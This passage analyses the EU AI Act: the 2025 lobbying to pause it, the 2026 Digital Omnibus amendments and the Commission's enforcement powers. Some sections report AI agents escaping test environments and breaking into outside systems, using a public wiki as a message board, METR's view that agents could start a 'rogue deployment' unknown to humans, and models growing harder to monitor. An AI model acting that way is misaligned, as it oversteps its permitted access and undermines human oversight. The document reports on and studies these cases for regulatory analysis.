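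It is also unclear whether the Commission can fine providers for breaches that began and ended within the year. Under the guidelines, it will fine providers "who are not fully compliant" on 2 August 2026. It clearly could fine a provider whose security is still weak after that date. A harder case is a provider that should have reported a death in March 2026 and never did. The Commission could argue that the failure to report is a continuing breach, and the provider could reply that the reporting deadline passed when nobody had the power to penalise it.

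METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied that year's most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. Such a deployment would be an early form of losing control over AI.

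METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research in May 2026 and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report drew on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence about the overall level of risk. The AI Office could only have asked for better evidence at that time, because it did not yet have the full powers needed to demand it.

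### The campaign to stop the clock

Early lobbying against the Act came mainly from large American technology companies, as heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* points out. In the summer of 2025, European companies and governments joined in. Poland raised a possible pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP. Dozens of start-ups and investors published an open letter the same month, Sifted reported. The Commission said in June that it was open to a pause if the tools for compliance weren't ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

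The best-known letter followed on 3 July. Its signatories asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. They accepted the Act's aims but complained of "unclear, overlapping, and increasingly complex EU regulations", according to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act*. They wanted the two years both to gain time and to change the duties through "further simplification of the new rules".

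RCR Wireless lists 50 companies and associations behind the letter, including an airline, a supermarket chain, a sugar producer and a maker of board games. Very few develop general-purpose models, and Mistral is the only well-known frontier developer among them. Most of the others buy AI or build it into products, so the high-risk rules would affect them far more than Article 55 would. Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs both later signed the code of practice.

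American pressure came from the government as well as from companies. Vice President JD Vance had attacked "excessive" EU regulation in February, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, also pressed for a delay of years (Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*). The effect of this American pressure is hard to judge because European executives were asking for a delay at the same time.

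The Commission refused the next day. "There is no stop the clock," its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists at the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He added that there was no grace period either, although the Act contained two. His reason was that Parliament and the Council had fixed the dates in law. They had, but the letter's signatories had asked the Commission to propose a change to that law. For the general-purpose rules, the Commission could have made the better argument that an amendment would come too late, since the rules would start in thirty days and even a fast amendment takes about half a year.

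Regnier also said that the Commission could discuss when companies would start to apply the code, mentioning the end of the year, and that it would propose a package of simplifications later in 2025. On 9 July, 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay or reopening of the Act, according to the *Open letter* (2025) published by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

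In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on European competitiveness, backed part of the campaign's demand. He called the Act "another source of uncertainty" and wanted to pause its next stage, on high-risk systems, "until we better understand the drawbacks". He made no such complaint about the rules for general-purpose models, where he said the codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines had "clarified responsibilities" (Markeviciute, 2025, *Five takeaways for tech from Draghi's speech*). Citing him in favour of delaying the whole Act goes well beyond his speech.

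A Commission official told Parliament on 22 September that an "overall moratorium" was not on the table, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). That left room for a partial delay, and by the end of the month the EU was considering one of up to a year for high-risk systems alone, SGH Warsaw School of Economics (2025) reported. In November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 and left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

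### Late guidance

The companies' case for delay is that official guidance came too late for them to prepare, complying is costly, the cost holds European companies back, and waiting would produce better rules.

The guidance did come late, leaving providers only about three weeks with the final code before the duties began, as the law firm King & Spalding (2025) noted. Three weeks is too short for a company to redesign its computer security. The Commission accepted this point when it gave signatories leeway, and named cybersecurity as its example.

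Frontier developers had more warning than these dates suggest. They saw three drafts of the code before the final version, and nearly thirteen months then passed before the Commission could fine anyone. Late guidance is therefore a good argument for the year without fines that they already had, but a weak one for two more years.

The argument for more time is much stronger for makers of high-risk products. They were waiting for harmonised standards, and the first one arrived two months after most high-risk rules were originally due to start. A company that sells software for sorting job applications would have had to guess what the authorities would accept. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*, written on behalf of smaller technology companies, cited the missing standards and asked for a delay to the high-risk rules only.

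EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) replied that companies were among those mainly responsible for the late standards they now cited as a reason for delay. This reply is fair to large companies with staff on the standards committees, but less fair to small firms that have never sent anyone to a meeting.

Henna Virkkunen of the Commission reportedly suggested in July 2025 that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. This would have been reasonable for high-risk systems, but it could have delayed the duties for general-purpose models until about 2031, because their standards might not arrive until 2030.

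### The cost of compliance

Evaluation, security and documentation all cost money, and a developer may lose sales while it finishes them. But the expensive duties apply to few companies, most of which are very large. If each outside evaluation costs €250,000, a provider that releases three models a year and needs four evaluations for each would pay €3 million a year. That is roughly 0.03% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026.

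Security costs more, and the expense would be a greater burden for a company of Mistral's size than for Google. In its guidelines, the Commission partly accounts for this by promising "particular consideration" to companies that had never released a second-tier model before August 2025, so that they could still launch on time.

The rules for high-risk AI systems affect a different group of companies, many of them small, and each must document its own system whatever its revenue. A fixed cost of €200,000 would be trivial for a frontier developer but could keep a start-up out of the market.

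The most quoted figure in this debate is Draghi's claim, from the same speech, that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, makes data about 20% more expensive for EU firms than for their American peers. The figure may be a good argument for reforming the GDPR, but it is not evidence of the AI Act's costs.

Postponement also saves companies less than it appears to. A company that must spend €20 million in 2027 instead of 2025 can use the money for two more years but still has to spend it. It avoids the expense only if legislators weaken the duty in the meantime, which may explain why the July signatories paired the pause with simplification.

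### European competitiveness

The third step in the companies' argument holds only if the costs are higher for European firms than for their competitors. Article 55 doesn't obviously have that effect, because it applies to any provider that sells in the EU, and most of the companies it covers are American. A two-year pause would have relieved OpenAI and Google of the same duties as Mistral, and the two American companies had more new frontier models to release.

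A better version of the argument is that European businesses build on American models and would fall behind if developers released those models late in Europe or not at all. The AI Office evidently took this risk seriously, since it promised to work with signatories so that models could reach the EU market without delay. The table of releases above shows little sign that the duties slowed developers during the first year, but this is weaker evidence of how developers will behave now that they can be fined.

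The competitive effect is more plausible for high-risk products. European manufacturers make a large share of their sales at home, so rules for the EU market burden them more than they burden an American or Chinese company that sells mostly elsewhere. Draghi's examples were critical infrastructure and health.

### Better rules later

Methods for testing models are immature and good outside evaluators are scarce, so a rule written in 2027 might be better than one written in 2025. The Commission partly agreed. Its guidelines said that, when enforcing the rules, it would take into account that outside evaluators are inexperienced and their methods inconsistent.

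But officials learn mostly by applying a rule. The compliance dialogues took place because providers already had duties to discuss. Under a two-year pause, the AI Office would have had no notifications or model reports to learn from, and outside evaluators would have had fewer customers. The Commission can also improve the details while the duties apply, and it has said the AI Office will review the code at least every two years.

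The experience with high-risk systems also gives reason to doubt that a pause will lead to better rules. Although Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates, Raposo found the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real" and concluded that the EU had only gained time. More time helps if somebody has a plan for using it, such as finishing a standard that is nearly ready. Draghi's wish to "better understand the drawbacks" is not such a plan, because the drawbacks of a rule are hard to observe when nobody has to follow it.

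### Risk that grows during the delay

Opponents of delay argue that AI becomes more dangerous while legislators wait. The best recent evidence on the speed of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

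Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

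At twice the earlier pace, a two-year pause allows as much progress as four years used to. The equivalent is 2.6 years at 1.3 times the earlier pace, and six years at three times. A legislature that considers two years a short wait is probably judging by the earlier pace.

The estimate has several weaknesses. It covers one company, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

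The argument doesn't depend on acceleration. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, used METR's older data to estimate that the length of coding task a model can complete was doubling about every 3.5 months. At that rate, task length grows roughly tenfold in a year and more than a hundredfold in two. Even at METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months, it grows tenfold in two years.

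More capable models are not necessarily riskier, since safeguards can improve too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July 2026 were low, which counts against the view that the year without fines was reckless. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic crossed it while the AI Office still had no power to demand the company's evidence.

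A two-year pause in the duties would have been much worse than the year without fines. Every model released before August 2027, including those in the table above, would have reached the market with no legal duty to assess its risks. If legislators had also postponed the dates in Article 111 by two years, those models would have had until August 2029 to comply.

This argument is weaker for high-risk products. Software that sorts job applications can discriminate against thousands of people, and a delay leaves more of them unprotected. That harm is serious, but it grows with the number of users and doesn't suddenly change in kind when a developer trains a stronger model.

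### Rewarding the companies that waited

Postponing a deadline can give both the companies that met it and those that didn't a reason to wait next time. Suppose a law requires two developers to spend €20 million each on security by a certain date. One spends the money on time, while the other bets on a postponement and spends nothing. If legislators then delay the deadline by two years, the second developer gains about €3.3 million in interest at a rate of 8%, and it gains more if the final rules are lighter.

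This reasoning is sound, but there is little direct evidence of how much it affects what companies do. It fits the events of summer 2025, when the Commission refused to move the date and 26 companies, including several that had wanted more time, signed the code within a month. But signing takes much less effort than carrying out the commitments, and some of the companies might have signed anyway for the lighter supervision.

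The effect also depends on why a company waited. A frontier developer knew roughly what Article 55 would require and could start work on evaluation and security immediately. A medical-device company with no standards to follow might have spent heavily on the wrong paperwork, so waiting could have been prudent. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) warns that even "targeted changes" could undermine legal certainty. But keeping the original date would have given the medical-device company little certainty either, because it had no reliable way to comply by then.

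### One delay after another

Opponents also fear that a first postponement makes a second more likely, and recent history gives them some support. On 4 July 2025 the Commission ruled out any pause, but in November it proposed one for high-risk systems. Companies then used that proposal to argue for more delay. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a 2026 lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, proposes pausing the whole Act, including the rules for general-purpose models, until at least August 2028. One aim was to "align all grace periods under a single application date", an argument that was possible only because the dates had already started to diverge.

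Concessions haven't satisfied business either. Politico interviewed 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about the EU's wider deregulation programme, and many found it too slow and too complicated (Stan 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). Their complaints covered far more than AI, but they suggest that demand for further changes will continue.

Legislators did not grant this request, though. The 2026 amendments left the general-purpose dates unchanged, probably in part because the Commission had kept them out of its proposal. A second delay is therefore more likely to affect the high-risk rules. Most of the standards for those rules were still unfinished in October 2026, and the new starting date is December 2027. If the standards bodies miss that date as well, companies will have the same good reason to ask for more time, and some will again ask for the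 delay to cover frontier models.

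## The Digital Omnibus: what the 2026 amendments changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which included part of what the campaign for a pause had asked for. It became law in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems by 12 or 16 months. They barely changed the duties of general-purpose model providers, and gave the AI Office more power over the products those providers build.

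### How an omnibus reopens settled text

An omnibus law changes several laws, or many parts of one law, in a single act. It suits corrections too small to justify separate laws. But EU procedure does not protect recently adopted articles from amendment, so an omnibus can change important provisions as easily as minor ones.

Parliament and the Council can add their own changes to a Commission proposal. The Commission proposed amending the AI Act and an aviation law. The final act also amends a machinery law and bans two kinds of AI system that the Commission had not mentioned.

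A package like this is hard to reject because a legislator who dislikes one of the 43 points amending the AI Act has to weigh it against the other 42 in the final vote. Legislators were also under time pressure, since most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply on 2 August 2026 if the amendments had not taken effect first. The amendments took effect six days before that date.

The same pressure also discouraged additions to the Omnibus. When Spain proposed a new ban, Belgium supported the aim but objected to "delaying the planned progress of the Digital Omnibus" to include it, according to comments collected by the Council of the European Union.

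### From proposal to law

The Commission discussed simplification with member states in June and September 2025, so this work was already under way in July, when its spokesman ruled out pausing the deadlines. Three consultations that spring drew 718 responses, although their main subjects were AI adoption, cybersecurity and data policy. A call for evidence on the package itself drew 513 more and closed on 14 October, five weeks before the proposal.

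The European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) without an impact assessment, the study that normally compares the effects of different options. The Commission called the amendments technical and wrote that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". This is unconvincing, because it could have compared a shorter delay or a fixed starting date, which the legislators later chose. The Commission did publish a staff paper on costs and estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million for businesses, administrations and the public.

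Parliament and the Council approved the final text in June 2026. The act is dated 8 July, the day the presidents of both institutions signed it. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July.

The final text is stricter than the proposal in several places. The Commission wanted to abolish the duty to register a system that falls in a high-risk area but its provider considers harmless. Parliament and the Council kept the duty and shortened the form. The Commission also wanted to replace companies' duty to train their staff in AI with a request that governments encourage training. The final text keeps the duty on companies but weakens it.

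Elsewhere, the legislators relaxed the rules more than the Commission had proposed. They moved machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime to the machinery sector's own law. They also told the Commission to identify, by August 2027, high-risk requirements that it can limit because other product laws protect people equally well.

### What stayed the same for model providers

The Digital Omnibus does not amend the classification rules in Articles 51 and 52, the basic duties in Article 53 or the four systemic-risk duties in Article 55, as its list of amendments goes from Article 50 to Article 56. It also does not amend the articles on the AI Office's powers over models and on fines for their providers. The Commission keeps its power to change the compute threshold, and that power renews automatically every five years unless Parliament or the Council objects.

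On paper, then, the answer to all five questions is no for the duties that bear most on catastrophic risk. A frontier developer still has the same duties, which apply from the same date, and risks the same fine for breaching them.

### The power to extend a code to everyone

The main loss for the regulation of models is the Commission's power, under Article 56(6) of the 2024 text, to approve a code of practice through an implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The Act did not define this phrase. On the broadest reading, the code would have become the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it. Meta, which had refused, would then have had to follow the code's rules on outside evaluation. On a narrower reading, approval would only have confirmed that signatories could rely on the code.

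The Commission announced in its proposal that it would give up this power, but its draft amendment would have replaced only the opening subparagraph of Article 56(6) and left the sentence containing the power in place. Parliament and the Council removed the power by replacing the whole paragraph.

The legislators said that codes don't need formal approval because they have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of compliance. Article 53 refers to an "approved" code, which left signatories uncertain whether a favourable assessment by the AI Office and the Board counted as approval. The preamble now confirms that providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

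The AI Office and the Board used to make that assessment jointly. Under the amendment, the Commission makes it alone, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Since the AI Office was already part of the Commission, only the member states on the Board lost influence.

Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows that the amendments kept the Commission's fallback power, in Article 56(9), to impose common rules if there is no adequate code of practice. The Commission has judged the existing code adequate, so it would have to reverse that judgement before it could bind companies that haven't signed. That would mean telling OpenAI, Google and the other signatories that the code they have followed is no longer adequate.

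This change is a small rollback. It removes a way to hold every provider to the same detailed rules, but the Commission had not used this power and its legal effect was unclear. The change mainly benefits companies that refuse to sign the code, which can keep proposing their own methods of compliance with less risk that the Commission will impose it on them.

### More power over providers' own products

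Article 75 concerns AI systems built on general-purpose models, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on its own models. The 2024 Act already let the AI Office supervise a system if its provider had also developed the underlying model. The amended article makes the Office exclusively responsible for such systems, including when the system and the model come from different companies in the same corporate group. The article also covers AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

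National authorities still supervise a start-up that builds recruitment software on OpenAI's model. They also supervise the providers of several kinds of system that the AI Office would otherwise supervise, including systems used in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and some systems provided by police forces and banks.

The Commission had proposed to define the Office's enforcement powers later, in an implementing act. Parliament and the Council wrote them into the statute instead, as Articles 75a to 75d. This makes them harder to weaken, because the Commission can't narrow them without a new law. It also spared the Office a wait for further rules. Under the new articles, the AI Office can:

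- enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff;
- order access to an AI system and require the company to preserve documents;
- appoint outside experts and auditors;
- accept a company's promises to comply, make them binding and close the case;
- fine companies for breaches, and charge daily penalties until they obey an order.

Daily penalties can reach 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. For a provider with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that would be about €2.7 million a day. The Office can also recover the full cost of its supervision from a company that has broken the rules. It must publish its decisions on fines and binding promises, which will help outsiders judge how strictly it enforces the law.

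National authorities can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must tell them within four months whether it will. It can refuse, but it must give reasons. The Act therefore makes it easier for national authorities to see when the Office decides not to act, at least where they have asked it to.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these changes as stronger central enforcement, which is accurate for AI systems. They affect catastrophic risk less directly, because these powers enforce the rules for systems, and none of those rules requires a provider to test whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen. That duty is in Article 55, which the AI Office already had separate powers to enforce.

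Evidence from an inspection could still be useful in a case about a model. Article 75a allows such information to be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, which arguably include enforcing Article 55. If inspectors examining a chatbot found an internal warning about the model's ability to write cyberattacks, the AI Office might be able to use it in a case about the model. A company would probably contest this in court.

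Until December 2027, no system legally counts as high-risk, so the Office's powers are mostly limited to enforcing the Act's bans and transparency rules. Providers of high-risk systems under its supervision will also have to report serious incidents to it, but that duty cannot have much effect before then.

The Omnibus lets the AI Office set up a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which companies develop and test a system under official supervision. Under the Act's existing sandbox rules, authorities cannot fine a participant that keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. Small companies get priority, and the protection from fines encourages them to test openly. But if a large developer were admitted with a major product, the same protection would reduce what it stood to lose from a breach.

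### A promise of resources

The European Commission estimated in its proposal that the AI Office would need 53 full-time posts to supervise these products, and that existing staff could move into 15 of them. If those 15 people came from the teams that supervise models, oversight under Article 55 would weaken.

Parliament and the Council responded by adding Article 64(3) to the proposal. The article requires that the Office receive "adequate resources" to enforce the Act. According to the preamble, these should include enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

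The provision strengthens the Office, but only weakly until money follows. It sets no number of posts and applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the Office's funding still depends on the annual negotiations over the EU budget. If the budget funded only ten of the 38 additional posts, the Office's supporters could cite Article 64(3) in protest but would struggle to prove a breach.

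### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. Under the 2024 text, this duty would have applied to every provider from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until 2 February 2027. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the delay was meant to leave time for a separate code of practice on marking.

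The legislators cut the extension for the marking duty from six months to four. Article 111(4) gave systems released before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply, while those released from 2 August onwards had to comply immediately. This postponed the duty without changing it. The delay has little bearing on catastrophic risk, although marking may help people detect the large-scale manipulation that the code of practice treats as a systemic risk.

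### New duties for providers

The two new bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They apply to products made for these purposes. They also apply to general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

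This second part is a significant new duty for companies that offer general-purpose systems. Measures suggested in the preamble include cleaning training data, teaching a system to refuse and filtering its output. Developers also use these measures to prevent systems from helping with weapons, but here the law specifies the unacceptable result, whereas under the code of practice each provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Legislators were evidently willing to set a firm limit when the harm was familiar and easy to describe.

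A less prominent change affects companies that supply models to makers of high-risk systems. The amended Article 25(4) expressly includes AI models among the supplies that require a written agreement, which must specify the information, technical access and other help the system's maker needs to comply with the Act. Another amendment makes a breach punishable by a fine. A hospital-software company, for instance, will be better placed to get safety information from the developer of the model it uses. However, the article is one of the high-risk rules, so it will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

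The Omnibus also allows model providers to use sensitive personal data, such as information about health or ethnicity, in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias.

### The delay for high-risk systems

The high-risk rules cover two groups of AI systems. For systems with sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, the amendments moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices, they moved it from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

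The Commission had proposed that the rules apply six or twelve months after it declared that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than the dates above. Parliament and the Council fixed the start at those dates instead. This gives companies certainty and removes the Commission's control over the timing, but it also means the rules can't start early if the standards are ready sooner.

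The delay will also have permanent effects. Under Article 111(2), the rules generally cover a system that was on the market before the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. A company that releases recruitment software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original date, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply by a fixed date, in August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

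The postponement thus changes which systems the rules cover as well as when they start. The effect depends on how often companies redesign their products. Software that changes significantly every few months will soon be covered, while a stable product may remain exempt for most of its life.

### The five questions applied

| Change | Commission's proposal | Final law | What changed under the five questions | Classification |
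|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties in Articles 53 and 55 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Nothing | None |
| Power to give a code general validity | Removal announced but not carried out in the draft | Removed | How the Commission can hold non-signatories to detailed rules | Small rollback |
| AI Office's control of systems | Exclusive, with powers defined later | Exclusive, with powers in the statute | Checking and the cost of a breach | Strengthening |
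| AI Office's resources | No provision | "Adequate resources" | Checking, if money follows | Weak strengthening |
| Marking by existing systems | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 | Date | Postponement |
| Registration of exempted systems | Abolished | Shorter form | What a provider must submit | Simplification |
| Sexual images and abuse material | No provision | Two bans | What a provider must do and the cost of a breach | Strengthening |
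| Help for makers of high-risk systems | No provision | Models named, fines added | What a supplier must do and the cost of a breach | Strengthening, delayed |
| High-risk rules | Flexible start | Fixed later dates | Date, and which systems are covered | Postponement with some permanent exemptions |

### Three verdicts on the Omnibus

Many businesses wanted more relief than the amendments gave. The industry lobbying paper had proposed pausing the whole Act until August 2028, but the amendments set that date only for AI in regulated products. Frontier developers got no delay to their model duties and took on some new obligations for their products. The Commission's estimated savings are also small for an economy of the EU's size. These points count against the amendments only if providers needed relief, and the case for delaying Article 55 was already weak.

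Others thought the Commission was weakening the Act too much. Taylor Wessing reports that the EU's data-protection authorities advised against one of the Commission's proposals because it would undermine accountability and public trust. Civil society groups had opposed reopening the Act at all. Their best evidence is the delay for high-risk systems, especially because some products may never have to comply. They also feared that reopening the Act would lead to cuts in the duties for frontier models, but this did not happen this time.

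A third group sees mostly procedural changes. The law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* argues that the proposal changed timing and implementation but not the Act's substantive obligations. Raposo likewise called the amendments more cosmetic than real. Kennedys' description fits the duties of model providers well but the rest of the package less well, since even the proposal would have abolished the registration duty and companies' duty to train staff, and the final law added two bans.

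For catastrophic risk, "mostly cosmetic" is the most accurate of the three verdicts on the text. The practical effect depends more on the AI Office's budget. With 38 additional posts, the Office could supervise the new products without taking staff from frontier models. Otherwise it would have to choose between the two, and no provision, including Article 64(3), requires it to put the models first.

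## Enforcement since August 2026

The Omnibus did not change frontier developers' duties, so the effect of those duties now depends mainly on whether the Commission checks for breaches and penalises them. The Commission has had the power to do both since 2 August 2026.

Each stage of enforcement lowers the fine a company can expect for leaving out a safeguard. Suppose a provider could save €10 million by skipping proper tests for one of the named risks, and that the fine would be €60 million. The AI Office might notice half the breaches, find enough evidence to prove half of those, and pursue half of the cases it can prove. Only one breach in eight then leads to a fine. The expected fine is €7.5 million, which is less than the provider saves by skipping the tests. If the office noticed every breach, the expected fine would double to €15 million and testing would be cheaper. Legislators would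 have to double the fine to get the same result.

Enforcement also affects arguments inside companies. Safety staff who want to delay a release can point out that the law requires more testing, but this will persuade few managers if the company's lawyers expect nobody to ask whether the testing was done.

### The ladder of powers

The Commission can act against a model provider in five ways, listed by article in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The last column shows which of them the Commission had publicly used by 6 December 2026.

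| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | Public use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | 91 | Demand documents and answers | Since August |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test a model, or have experts test it | None |
| Order to comply or reduce risk | 93 | Make a provider meet a neglected duty or add safeguards | None |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | Limit or end a model's availability in the EU | None |
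| Fine | 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

An information request is the mildest step. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, and can fine the company if it still doesn't respond, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer.

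*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how an evaluation works. The European Commission can ask for access to the model through a programming interface, and to its weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. It can demand every level of access that the provider's employees have. This goes well beyond the code of practice, which gives outside evaluators access to a model's internals only where appropriate.

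The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logs that would record the tests. Otherwise the provider could study the questions and train its next model to pass.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with a provider in the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it may make some of the best-qualified evaluators harder to appoint, because they already test models for providers.

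Under Article 93, the Commission can order extra safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. The Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider first. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

The strongest orders restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It must first find an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The power to order interim measures comes from the implementing regulation, so a provider would probably argue in court that the Act itself doesn't support it.

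The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A start-up with €50 million in sales could be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the file. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the decision rested on misleading information or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

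The Commission doesn't have to use these powers in order. For example, it can fine a provider for refusing access to a model even if it hasn't proved that the model is dangerous.

### The 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026 several developers disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise.

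These cases were much smaller than a catastrophe, but they involve loss of human control, one of the three catastrophic risks in the code. They also relate to most of the second-tier duties. The Commission could ask whether the companies had foreseen the risk, whether their test environments were secure, whether outsiders had examined them and how quickly the companies reported what had happened.

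A British research centre counted more than 300 incidents of AI "out of control" in July and 1,600 for the year, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. These totals depend heavily on how an incident is defined, and most of the cases were presumably far milder than a break-in. But if only one in a hundred were serious, the AI Office would still have had about three from July to examine.

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, Euractiv reported. It also filed a report on a case in which its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. But it didn't report an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required a report. Researchers made the May incident public on 11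 September.

Outsiders may not learn whether a company filed its report on time. OpenAI publicly confirmed the Graz case on 5 September, and the Commission confirmed two days later that it had received a report. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when the report had arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the case for weeks, and the code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from two to fifteen days. If the case was serious enough for those deadlines to apply, the arrival date would show whether OpenAI had met its commitment.

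### What the Commission has asked

Accounts differ on when the Commission sent its first information requests. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) dates them to 29 August and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among more than 30 recipients. In an interview Euractiv published on 26 August, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen declined to name any recipient but said the Commission had sent the requests that week. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August, the Monday of that week.

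The Commission sent the copyright questions to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. It sent the safety questions to an unstated number of developers of the most advanced models. It asked how these developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release.

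Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. In September the Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say whether either had received a formal request. The companies whose agents had just broken into other organisations may therefore have faced only informal questions at first. The fine for misleading answers applies to formal requests, so a company probably risks less by giving a vague answer in a conversation.

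By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the break-ins, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It did so after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' reporting. The demand came more than two months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

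In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which matters because developers rely on monitoring to catch future incidents.

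The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open as early as December. Fifteen weeks after the first requests, the Commission had not announced any formal model evaluations, orders or fines.

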